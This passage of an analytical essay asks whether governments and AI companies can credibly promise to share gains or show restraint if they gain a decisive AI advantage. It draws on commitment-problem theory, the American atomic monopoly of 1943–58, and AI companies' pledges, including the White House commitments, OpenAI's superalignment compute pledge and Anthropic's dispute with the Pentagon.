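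Signals can also go wrong. CSET warns that the US government's talk of democratic AI could alienate partners who don't share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy. OpenAI's "democratic" partnership with the United Arab Emirates invites that charge. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that a government and its companies can send a powerful signal by acting together. In September 2026, however, Anthropic proposed a slower pace and Donald Trump rejected it.

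Later researchers have been more doubtful about signals of good intentions in particular. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that a developer can't easily show that its project is harmless because AI has so many uses, and that the information needed to prove it may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses.

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that states find it harder to reassure others than to threaten them, especially when they are gaining power. A rising state's threats become more believable because it will be more willing to fight later. Its friendly behaviour becomes less informative because it may be friendly only while it is weak. In the early 2000s, for example, China mostly cooperated with American-led institutions, but it would have done the same to keep growing undisturbed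 if it had meant to challenge them later. A company or country that is pulling ahead in AI has the same difficulty reassuring others.

Patell and Guest conclude that sunk costs are nearly useless for a state on its way to a decisive advantage. If spending $100 billion persuaded rivals not to attack, a government planning to conquer them would spend it at least as readily as a peaceful one, because it would gain more from being left alone. Tied hands could work only if the penalty for breaking the promise were at least as large as the gain from breaking it.

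### The commitment problem as an inequality

Even a sincere speaker has a commitment problem if others expect it to break its word once it can. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this problem to help explain why rational states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his argument to superintelligence. In its example, Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville in a war. Normally Weakville could accept about 20% of whatever they disagreed about, and both would avoid the losses of a war. But if AI will soon raise Strongland's chance to 100%, Weakville would expect Strongland to break the settlement, and might prefer to fight while it still has a 20% chance of winning.

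Fearon described three situations in which states can't commit to keeping an agreement: when power is shifting, when striking first brings an advantage, and when the thing in dispute will affect future power. Powell (2006) showed that the same basic mechanism underlies all three. A decisive AI advantage could involve each of them, since an AI lead shifts power, may make it advantageous to strike first, and is itself something states might bargain over.

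The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson found the same problem inside countries. In their account of how democracy spread in the nineteenth century, rulers who feared a revolution could promise to redistribute wealth, but the crowds knew the promise would no longer bind the rulers once the crowds had gone home. Rulers therefore gave the people the vote, which let them demand redistribution in later years too.

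A simple inequality shows how this applies to AI. It is an illustration built for this purpose, with invented numbers, and not a result from the literature. An actor that has promised to share a fraction *s* of its gains *V* will keep the promise if

r + (1 − a)C ≥ sV

*C* is the penalty that others could impose for breaking the promise if the promiser had no advantage. The advantage removes a fraction *a* of their power to impose it, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The promiser also places a value *r* on keeping the promise in itself, perhaps because it believes in the cause or cares about its good name.

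Suppose the gains are worth 100 and the holder has promised half of them, so breaking the promise would save it 50. Others could impose a penalty of 60, and keeping the promise is worth 5 to the holder. With no advantage, the holder would lose 65 by breaking the promise, more than the 50 it would save, so it shares. At *a* = 0.25, the penalty has fallen to 45, so the holder would lose exactly as much as it would save. At any higher *a*, it does better by breaking the promise, even if others still have almost three-quarters of their power to punish it.

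| Power to punish removed by the advantage (*a*) | Largest share the holder would still hand over |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 1 | 5% |

A modest promise therefore lasts longer than a generous one. A holder that had promised 5% would keep its word even if nobody could punish it for defaulting, because its own reasons would be enough.

The table keeps *V* fixed, but a decisive advantage would probably make the gains much larger. If they rose to 1,000 and nothing else changed, the holder would hand over at most 6.5%, even if its advantage removed none of the penalty. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, in which a penalty that seems huge today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. But such a country might also care less about each extra trillion dollars. If giving up half of its new wealth felt like losing only 5,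 it would keep the promise at any level of advantage. This seems more plausible for money than for control, since a holder that shared control could no longer be sure of getting its way on anything.

*r* can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. The president who makes a promise may have left office by the time it matters, and someone who sincerely meant to share power may feel differently after gaining it. OpenAI's founders worried about this with Elon Musk in 2017.

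### Which devices survive a large advantage

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back on it is either impossible or carries a penalty. Most existing ways of making commitments rely on penalties, and a decisive advantage would weaken the people who are supposed to impose them.

A judge can order a company to follow its charter because the state is stronger than the company. Corporate law could therefore still bind a company that had beaten all its competitors, unless the company could also override its own government. Long before a company has that power, the people who control it can often change its obligations, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it replaced its profit caps with ordinary shares.

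In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies make a legal commitment in advance to donate a significant part of any "extremely large profits", meaning profits that a company couldn't earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The money would benefit humanity broadly, and especially people harmed by the technology. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way, in part because taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories make monopoly profits.

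A company gives up little by signing the clause while such profits look unlikely. This makes companies easier to persuade, but it also makes their signatures weak evidence of generosity. The clause could still bind a company if someone had the money and the legal right to sue to enforce it, though O'Keefe and colleagues say it is not a "bullet-proof solution". It covers only gains, not control, and like the rest of company law, it would work best on a company that was extremely rich but still subject to the courts.

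Treaties are harder to enforce than contracts, because no police force can make a great power comply. States can still threaten each other with sanctions, lost trade or an end to cooperation on other matters. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, calls such institutions "weak commitments and costly signals". A treaty can make punishment more certain by making it automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, if a participant reported serious violations, UN sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But this threat works only if sanctions hurt the country that breaks the agreement, and they might barely affect one with a decisive advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that no realistic commitment could change states' incentives if they thought their survival was at stake.

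Shared control of chips has a better chance. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The plan relies on this risk to make the promise credible, though Dario Amodei lists foreign governments seizing data centres as a danger. American companies have already put many chips in the Gulf, but those would be a poor guarantee for China or Brazil, because the United Arab Emirates depends on the United States for more chips and would have little reason to punish it on anyone else's behalf.

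The chips abroad would also have to be worth enough to deter a country with far more at home, and the United States might use its advantage to take them back by force. Patell and Guest answer that a host able to destroy the chips quickly would force the attacker to strike two targets at once. Sharing control of a model's weights, for example by dividing the key needed to run them among several governments, would have a further weakness, because the holder could train another model and keep the whole key.

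Patell and Guest also consider making abuse impossible. The United States could build its AI without the capabilities needed to overpower others, or build weapons that physically can't fire first. These limits would not depend on anyone's power to punish, so they could hold even if the advantage were very large. But other governments would have to check that the limits worked and that no secret data centre was training a model without them. A harmless-looking research model might also invent a weapon that had no such limits. Chips with suitable built-in controls might take several years to develop.

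Some of these devices could cause disasters. Patell and Guest describe a switch that would cut the power to America's military data centres if it detected an American first strike. A rival that faked the evidence of a strike could disarm the United States. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns more generally that the ability to make binding commitments could aid extortion and brinkmanship, because a threat that nobody can withdraw is very persuasive.

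The simplest way around the commitment problem is to transfer something before the advantage exists. Suppose the holder in the example had already given away shares worth 40 of the promised 50 and could not take them back. Only the remaining 10 would then be left to withhold, and the holder would hand over that 10 until *a* reached about 0.92.

It matters what the leader transfers. Shares depend on courts for protection, so a leader above the law could confiscate them. Chips, published weights and trained engineers let other countries build and run their own AI, which keeps *a* lower. Acemoglu and Robinson's rulers did something similar when they gave people the vote instead of a larger handout. But a country that used such help to catch up could also misuse the AI or neglect safety, and the leader would have given up part of the lead it might need in order to slow down.

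The weaker side also has reason to seek a binding promise early. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which studies bargaining between people and AI systems, finds that a commitment device is most likely to work if the two sides create it while humans still have leverage. The same reasoning applies to allies such as the Netherlands, whose bargaining power over chips may not last.

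### Why words might still bind

The inequality treats "others" as one group, but an actor that could override every foreign rival might still have to answer to people at home. Suppose that, of a total penalty of 60, foreigners could impose 40 and voters 20. If AI removed only the foreigners' power, the actor would still hand over up to 25% of its gains.

Political scientists call the political penalty a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment an *audience cost*. Michael Tomz tested the idea in survey experiments, published in 2007, that asked Americans to judge a president's response to an invasion abroad. They disapproved more of a president who threatened to push the invader back and then did nothing than of one who had stayed out from the start. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats imposed equal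 audience costs on Donald Trump, so party loyalty does not necessarily cancel the effect. Other countries may notice it too. In *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, a survey experiment with 1,404 Americans, people in a threatened country correctly recognised that a foreign leader would be penalised at home for backing down.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard questioned in 2011 how much this matters outside surveys. They argued that leaders in real crises rarely make threats clear enough to trap themselves, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier statement. Both points apply to AI. A promise to "benefit all of humanity" is so vague that it would be hard to catch anyone breaking it, and American voters who had become much richer might not mind if their government broke a promise to give other countries a share.

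These experiments are also about threats, and promises of restraint may have a weaker effect. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were smaller for assurances than for threats, or didn't appear at all, though Patell and Guest cite one which found that audience costs could make assurances credible. Yoder argues that a hawkish public has little reason to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Foreign allies might punish the leader, but only if they have other partners to turn to, and allies that depend on American AI may not.

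Audience costs should therefore protect some AI promises much better than others. Americans would probably punish a president who cancelled a fund that paid them a share of AI profits, but they have much less reason to punish one who broke a promise to Indonesia.

Frank Schimmelfennig described another way for weaker parties to use a stronger one's words, which he called *rhetorical entrapment*. For decades, western European governments had said that their community was open to all European democracies. After 1989, the countries of central and eastern Europe asked to join. Several members were reluctant because they stood to lose money and influence, but they couldn't openly refuse without appearing to betray their own principles. The applicants quoted those principles back to them and eventually joined the European Union. Schimmelfennig argued that neither the applicants' bargaining power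 nor the members' material interests could explain the enlargement.

The case is encouraging because the applicants had very little power to punish anyone. In the inequality, entrapment mostly works through *r*, which doesn't depend on others' strength. Other countries could invoke China's promise of equal rights to AI, or OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival, in the same way. But the EU's members cared about their standing with each other, and enlargement didn't require them to give up anything comparable to a decisive advantage. An actor that had never committed itself to sharing, as the US government mostly hasn't, would also be harder to shame.

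Employees can give an AI company's promises some force even if no outsider can sue to enforce them. Some people join a company because they believe in its mission, and they might leave for a competitor if the company abandoned it. But employees don't always use this power to limit their leaders, as OpenAI's staff showed when they demanded Sam Altman's return. Employees would also have less leverage if AI did more of the research, because a company that needed fewer people could more easily ignore those who objected.

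Patell and Guest suggest that the AI could take on part of this role. A developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave, and train the model to refuse orders that violated that sovereignty. Developers can't yet make models follow such rules reliably, and the Pentagon insists on "any lawful use" in its contracts, so it probably wouldn't welcome the refusals. Even a reliable model would hold its owner back only until the owner trained a successor without the rule, unless the model also refused to help build one.

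Even weak evidence of good intentions may be worth having, because a rival doesn't need to be certain of them to decide against an attack. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 10%. If American promises and institutions lowered the last figure to 20%, the combined risk would be 5%. That could be enough to prevent an attack by a government willing to go to war over a risk of 8%.

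## The American atomic monopoly, 1943 to 1958

The United States made promises about the atomic bomb before it had one, and was then the only country to have it from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Its conduct in those four years is probably the closest precedent for a state that gains a large lead after saying how it would use one. Within a year of the war's end, the United States broke its promise to keep sharing with Britain, but it never fought a war to keep its monopoly.

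### What Roosevelt and Truman promised

Britain was ahead in atomic research in 1941, but the American project overtook it the next year. In July 1942 John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British work, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's pioneering research was "a dwindling asset" and that the country should propose a merger while it still had something to offer. By December President Franklin Roosevelt had restricted what American scientists could tell the British, and Churchill spent much of 1943 negotiating to regain access.

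Roosevelt and Churchill signed the resulting Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. The full text is in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943). They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it "without each other's consent". Their scientists would exchange research fully, but would share the design of large plants only where this helped to finish the bomb sooner. Churchill disclaimed any interest in postwar commercial gains beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world".

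Britain gained a real share of control because it could veto the bomb's use. But it had only limited access to the industrial methods, and its share of the gains depended on what the president considered fair. No government or AI company is publicly known to have offered a partner a comparable veto over its AI.

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short aide-mémoire recording their conversation at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the atomic project with a view to international control, and agreed that full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". As written, this commitment to collaborate is stronger than nearly any promise about AI, because it names the beneficiary, covers the period after victory and doesn't allow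 the stronger side to withdraw alone.

Harry Truman became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945. In his Navy Day speech that October, two months after the United States had dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities, he said that American possession of the weapon was "no threat to any nation" and that Americans regarded it as "a sacred trust". He then reviewed 47 warships while more than 1,200 naval aircraft flew overhead, according to TIME's *The Presidency Power Peace*. Nobody could enforce the "sacred trust" in court, and the same is true of OpenAI's later "fiduciary duty" to humanity. TIME's *The Nations Big Two* said that the Russians, who had "neither God nor (as yet) plutonium", would have to trust the United States.

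Less than three weeks later, Truman issued a joint declaration with Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, and Mackenzie King of Canada. In the Truman Library's transcript (1945), the three countries offered to exchange basic science with any nation that did the same. They also offered to share detailed industrial information with other UN members "just as soon as effective enforceable safeguards" against military use existed. The condition was reasonable, but it let the countries with the knowledge wait until they were satisfied with the safeguards.

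### How the sharing with Britain ended

The next day, 16 November 1945, the three leaders signed a brief memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Britain then asked for American help building reactors to make plutonium. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum apparently written for a summit in 1953, gives Truman's reply. Truman said the phrase covered only basic scientific information, that nobody had told him it meant help with building plants, and that he wouldn't have understood it that way when he signed.

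Truman's reading had some support. A longer document officials wrote at the same meetings also limited the cooperation to basic research. According to a U.S. State Department note, Attlee urged King to take a strong position on what the phrase meant, and King declined. But Truman's reading is hard to reconcile with the Hyde Park text, which covered military and commercial purposes and required both sides to agree before collaboration could stop.

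American officials also worried about putting plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. They thought the UN Charter would require them to register a new agreement publicly, which might damage the UN's talks on international control. The British answered that cooperation was already "neither full nor effective". Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less in areas that benefited Britain.

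Congress settled the argument with the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act prohibited officials from passing "restricted data" on atomic weapons and materials to any foreign country, with death as the maximum penalty. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

### A promise that Congress had not seen

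Congress passed the act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. In 1954 Churchill told the House of Commons that the Quebec Agreement had been too secret to reveal to Parliament, so "the question of ratification did not arise here or in the United States" (Hansard, 1954). After Roosevelt's death, even the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park text, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. Churchill's reply enclosed a photograph of it that a "trusted officer" had flown out (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*). The American copy turned up years later among papers on naval matters, apparently because someone had assumed that "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the atomic project, referred to boiler tubes.

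A spy for Soviet military intelligence reported details of the Quebec Agreement to Moscow on 4 September 1943, 16 days after the signing, but the congressional committee on atomic energy did not hear a summary until May 1947. Churchill showed Senator McMahon the text in January 1952, as he later told the Commons (Hansard).

Telling Congress might not have saved the promise. When the committee learned in 1947 that Britain could veto the use of American bombs, its members were outraged and pressed Truman to get rid of the veto. Congress had also debated the act soon after the arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, and it might have ended the sharing anyway. But it would have had to break a promise it knew about. Britain, no longer bound to keep the promise secret, could also have shamed the American government by quoting it in public, as the applicants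 to the European Union later did with western Europe's.

Britain still had uranium to bargain with. The act didn't immediately affect the joint arrangements for buying ore, as Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, told the committee that ran them (U.S. State Department). Under an interim deal in July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally. By late 1947 Britain had far more ore than it could use, while the American programme was running short.

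In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with an arrangement called the *modus vivendi*. The United States got most of the available ore, and Britain gave up its remaining say over the bomb's use. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine technical areas, though Arneson admits that they shared less than Britain wanted. This time officials consulted the congressional committee. Robert Lovett of the U.S. State Department wrote in draft remarks to its members that he was pleased they knew about the cooperation, "as was not formerly the case".

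Britain probably gave up its best bargaining asset for little in return. The Netherlands and Taiwan may face a similar choice about when to use their leverage over chips.

In 1949 American officials offered to reserve American-made bombs for Britain if it cut back its own programme. Britain would have had nuclear weapons years sooner, but it refused to "depend on others for weapons of this supreme importance". A government that buys "sovereign AI" running on a foreign company's closed model accepts roughly the same bargain.

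### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. Stimson had argued in 1945 that unless Washington made the Soviet Union a full partner, Moscow would begin "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character", according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, was much less willing to approach Moscow. In March 1946 Acheson and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, proposed an international body that would run the dangerous parts of atomic energy itself (*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, 1946, reproduced by Atomic Archive).

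Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as negotiator, took a modified version to the UN in June. Under the Baruch Plan, no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules, and the United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused. It wanted all countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and it insisted on keeping its veto.

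Neither side could assure the other that it would keep an agreement. Under the American plan, if the controls had taken five years to set up and Congress had changed its mind in the fourth, the Soviet Union would have lost four years of work and the United States would still have had its bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. By July 1947 the British government was reporting "little or no progress" on the remaining disagreements (Hansard (1947)).

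In January of that year, according to Papers Past's *Collective Security*, Truman said the United States sought no monopoly in atomic energy, only safeguards against its military use. He may have been sincere. The Baruch Plan offered to share control of atomic energy, an offer the United States has not made for AI in any of its policies. But even if everyone had kept to the plan, the United States would have been the only country that had ever built a bomb, and could presumably have built another faster than anyone else.

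### Why there was no war to keep the monopoly

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the bomb. Truman reminded the UN in October 1946 that its Charter forbade the threat or use of force against other states, and that 23 members had accepted that waging aggressive war was a crime for which individuals could stand trial (Truman Library (1946)). His government did not start such a war, and by that measure it kept the promise of the Navy Day speech.

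It isn't clear how much the promise had to do with this. In 1947 the United States had only about a dozen bombs, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. The Soviet Union was confident enough to blockade West Berlin in 1948, when only the Americans had atomic weapons. In terms of the earlier inequality, the Soviet Union kept much of its power to punish, so the monopoly was not a decisive advantage. NSC 68, a secret American policy paper of 1950, rejected preventive war partly because a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and partly because it probably wouldn't make Moscow surrender. Only the first reason would still apply to a state with a decisive AI advantage.

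Truman's promise not to threaten anyone did not rule out using the bomb again. In 1953, while trying to end the Korean War, his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, proposed announcing that the United States would "feel free to use the atomic bomb" in certain circumstances, according to the Claremont Review of Books' *Addendum to Eisenhower’s New Look*.

Britain's veto, the one precise limit on American use of the bomb, disappeared much sooner. Britain formally consented to the bombing of Japan in July 1945. That November the allies reduced the requirement from consent to consultation, and in 1948 they dropped it. Truman's public assurance was vaguer than the veto Roosevelt had secretly granted, but it lasted longer. This was probably because keeping it meant forgoing a war that few Americans wanted, while the veto might one day have stopped the US government from doing something it thought essential.

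### Sharing after the monopoly

Eisenhower called the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation". In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN on 8 December 1953, he proposed that governments contribute uranium and other nuclear materials to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, though it became more of an inspector than a supplier of nuclear material. The United States also helped many countries build research reactors. It thus shared access to nuclear technology and, potentially, the gains from it, but didn't share weapons or give other countries any say over its arsenal.

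Britain regained access to weapons information more slowly. Churchill pointed out in July 1954 that American law bound the president as much as his officials (Hansard), so even a willing president couldn't resume the old collaboration on his own. Congress relaxed the law that year. In 1956 Eisenhower agreed to give Britain submarine reactor technology, then had to withdraw the offer when the congressional committee objected.

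Two events in late 1957 helped him. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. The next summer, Congress allowed the exchange of weapons data with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own, and only Britain qualified. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. At a meeting in August, the Americans disclosed details of nine weapon designs and the British disclosed details of seven. The US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that some of the British advances would be useful.

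The end of the monopoly made sharing easier, because keeping the secret from Britain no longer kept it from Moscow. But that wasn't enough, since nine years passed between the first Soviet test and the 1958 agreement. Those years included the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a spy in the British wartime team, and a long struggle to persuade Congress. By then Britain also had something to trade. It had received the least help when it most needed it, and got full cooperation only after showing that it could build the weapons anyway, a condition under which an ally with no programme of its own would have got nothing.

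The 1958 agreement has lasted far longer than Roosevelt's promise, and the two governments extended it indefinitely in 2024. Congress had approved it, the text was mostly public, and both sides gained from it. Britain gave up some of its independence in return, because it came to rely on American missiles and on technology it couldn't pass on without American permission.

### Lessons for AI and their limits

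Sharing repeatedly required the United States to give up secrets, security or commercial advantage, and few American voters had a reason to insist on it. In a poll in September 1949, 72% of Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets with England. Restraint only required the country not to start a terrible war. This suggests that a leading AI power's promise not to attack others is more credible than its promise to share, at least while others can still fight back. If they can't, the American record is much less reassuring, because others could always fight back against the United States.

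The comparison is weaker on ownership. The American government owned the bomb, so Congress could end the sharing with one law. Private companies own most frontier AI models and can share them without asking Congress, for example by publishing the weights. But a government can override a company's promise, as the American government did when it froze Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026. Allies that rely on such a promise might want to know whether the company's government has agreed to it.

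Rivals may also copy AI faster than they copied the bomb. The Soviet Union, with the help of spies, needed four years to match the first American bomb, and Britain needed seven. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were probably less than a year behind the best American ones. A shorter lead gives its holder less time to abuse it or to negotiate. But if AI can help design its successors, as an atomic bomb could not, a lead of months might grow in a way that the American lead of 1945 did not.

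The greatest difference from AI may be civilian value. In August 1945 Truman said that atomic energy couldn't yet compete commercially with coal, oil or water power (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Truman Reports, “It is an Atomic Bomb”*), though in October he told Congress that it might prove more revolutionary than the wheel (Truman Library). Keeping the technology at home therefore cost American companies few sales. AI companies lose money as soon as they withhold a model, so they will probably share access more readily than the American government shared atomic secrets.

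Dario Amodei modelled his entente's offer to share AI with other countries on Atoms for Peace, which depended on giving countries reactors without giving them bombs. But in 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive using plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, both for peaceful purposes. Civilian and military AI are even harder to separate, so a coalition that shared its best civilian AI would often be sharing military capability too.

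## What happened when AI promises were tested

Several AI companies have already had to choose between a public promise and money, computing power or a government's favour. None held a decisive AI advantage at the time, so competitors, customers and officials could still push back.

### Scoring the White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included letting outsiders test their models for dangers, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting what the models could and couldn't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept them.

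The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator for which they found enough evidence.

| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
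| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies scored about 53% on average. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower one can be right, because the five companies that scored above zero each met at most two of the three indicators, so together they earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

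These scores measure only what companies disclose, so a company that guarded its weights perfectly but published nothing about it would get no points for doing so. Companies also have decent reasons to publish little about security. Some points came too easily. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for watermarking them, and Meta got the point for protecting children because of its charity partnerships, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse.

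The scoring was also fairly subjective. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest. They awarded points a little over half the time, so they would have agreed on about 50% by chance. That puts kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, at roughly 0.5.

It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, suit each company's role, and require companies to report publicly on what they did. No one seems to have published comparable scores for the companies' conduct since 2024.

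### OpenAI's 20% for superalignment

One of the five indicators that OpenAI missed was giving its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. Its best-known broken promise was also about resources, but for a different team. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

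OpenAI was then selling ChatGPT as fast as it could get chips to run it, so any chip the team used couldn't serve customers or train the next product. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

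Sam Altman accepted that OpenAI had more to do on safety. That summer, after American senators asked about the pledge, he described it as a commitment of at least 20% of computing resources to safety work "across the entire company". This was a different promise, because ordinary work on making ChatGPT safe for customers could count towards it.

The pledge applied only to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many listeners probably assumed that the share would stay at 20% as the company grew. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by then, the pledge would have covered 20,000 of them, or only 2% of its compute once it had a million chips. The pledge's four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time. But it has apparently never published figures that would let anyone check its progress, and the team it made the promise to no longer exists.

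### Two pledges that companies withdrew

Google promised in June 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract for that work lapse. In October 2018 it also dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles and partly because it lacked some of the required security certifications. So the pledge probably led Google to give up possible revenue in its first year.

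In February 2025 Google deleted the list of AI uses it had said it wouldn't pursue. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead AI development. They said companies and governments with democratic values should therefore work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, conditions that would allow a good deal of military work.

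Google announced that its promise no longer applied. It could do so because it had never said how long the promise would last or given anyone else a say in changing it.

Anthropic also dropped a promise, one more closely related to a decisive advantage. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up with their dangers. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to stop alone while its competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would publish its safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

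Kaplan reasonably argues that if the most careful company stopped, less careful ones would take the lead. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023, when it already had strong competitors, and the pledge was valuable mainly because it would apply when stopping was difficult.

According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so its remaining commitment applies mainly when it is well ahead. That makes the commitment useful for judging what Anthropic would do with a decisive advantage, since a company in that position would lose least by pausing. However, Anthropic would decide for itself whether its lead was big enough, and a company that enjoyed being ahead might always judge some rival to be too close.

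### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On the day the new policy took effect, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic an ultimatum about a different promise. Anthropic had long refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and its Pentagon contracts had never included either use. It was open to other military work. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

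The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", as quoted by Common Dreams. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, Hegseth warned that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make it remove its safeguards. These threats were hard to reconcile, since they treated Claude as both too risky to use and too valuable to do without.

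Each side had a serious argument. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's chief executive, so it is reasonable to want elected officials to decide how the army fights. Anthropic replied that it did not want to make operational decisions and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. According to Fortune (2026), Parnell also said the military had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. If so, the exceptions would hardly have restricted the Pentagon. But some of what Anthropic feared is lawful, such as the government's bulk purchases of personal data.

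Amodei refused. On 27 February, Donald Trump told federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon formally imposed the designation on 4 March, which stopped the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

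#### Two courts, two answers

The government had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) summarises both. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under the first law was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one.

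The court's majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would change the model to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

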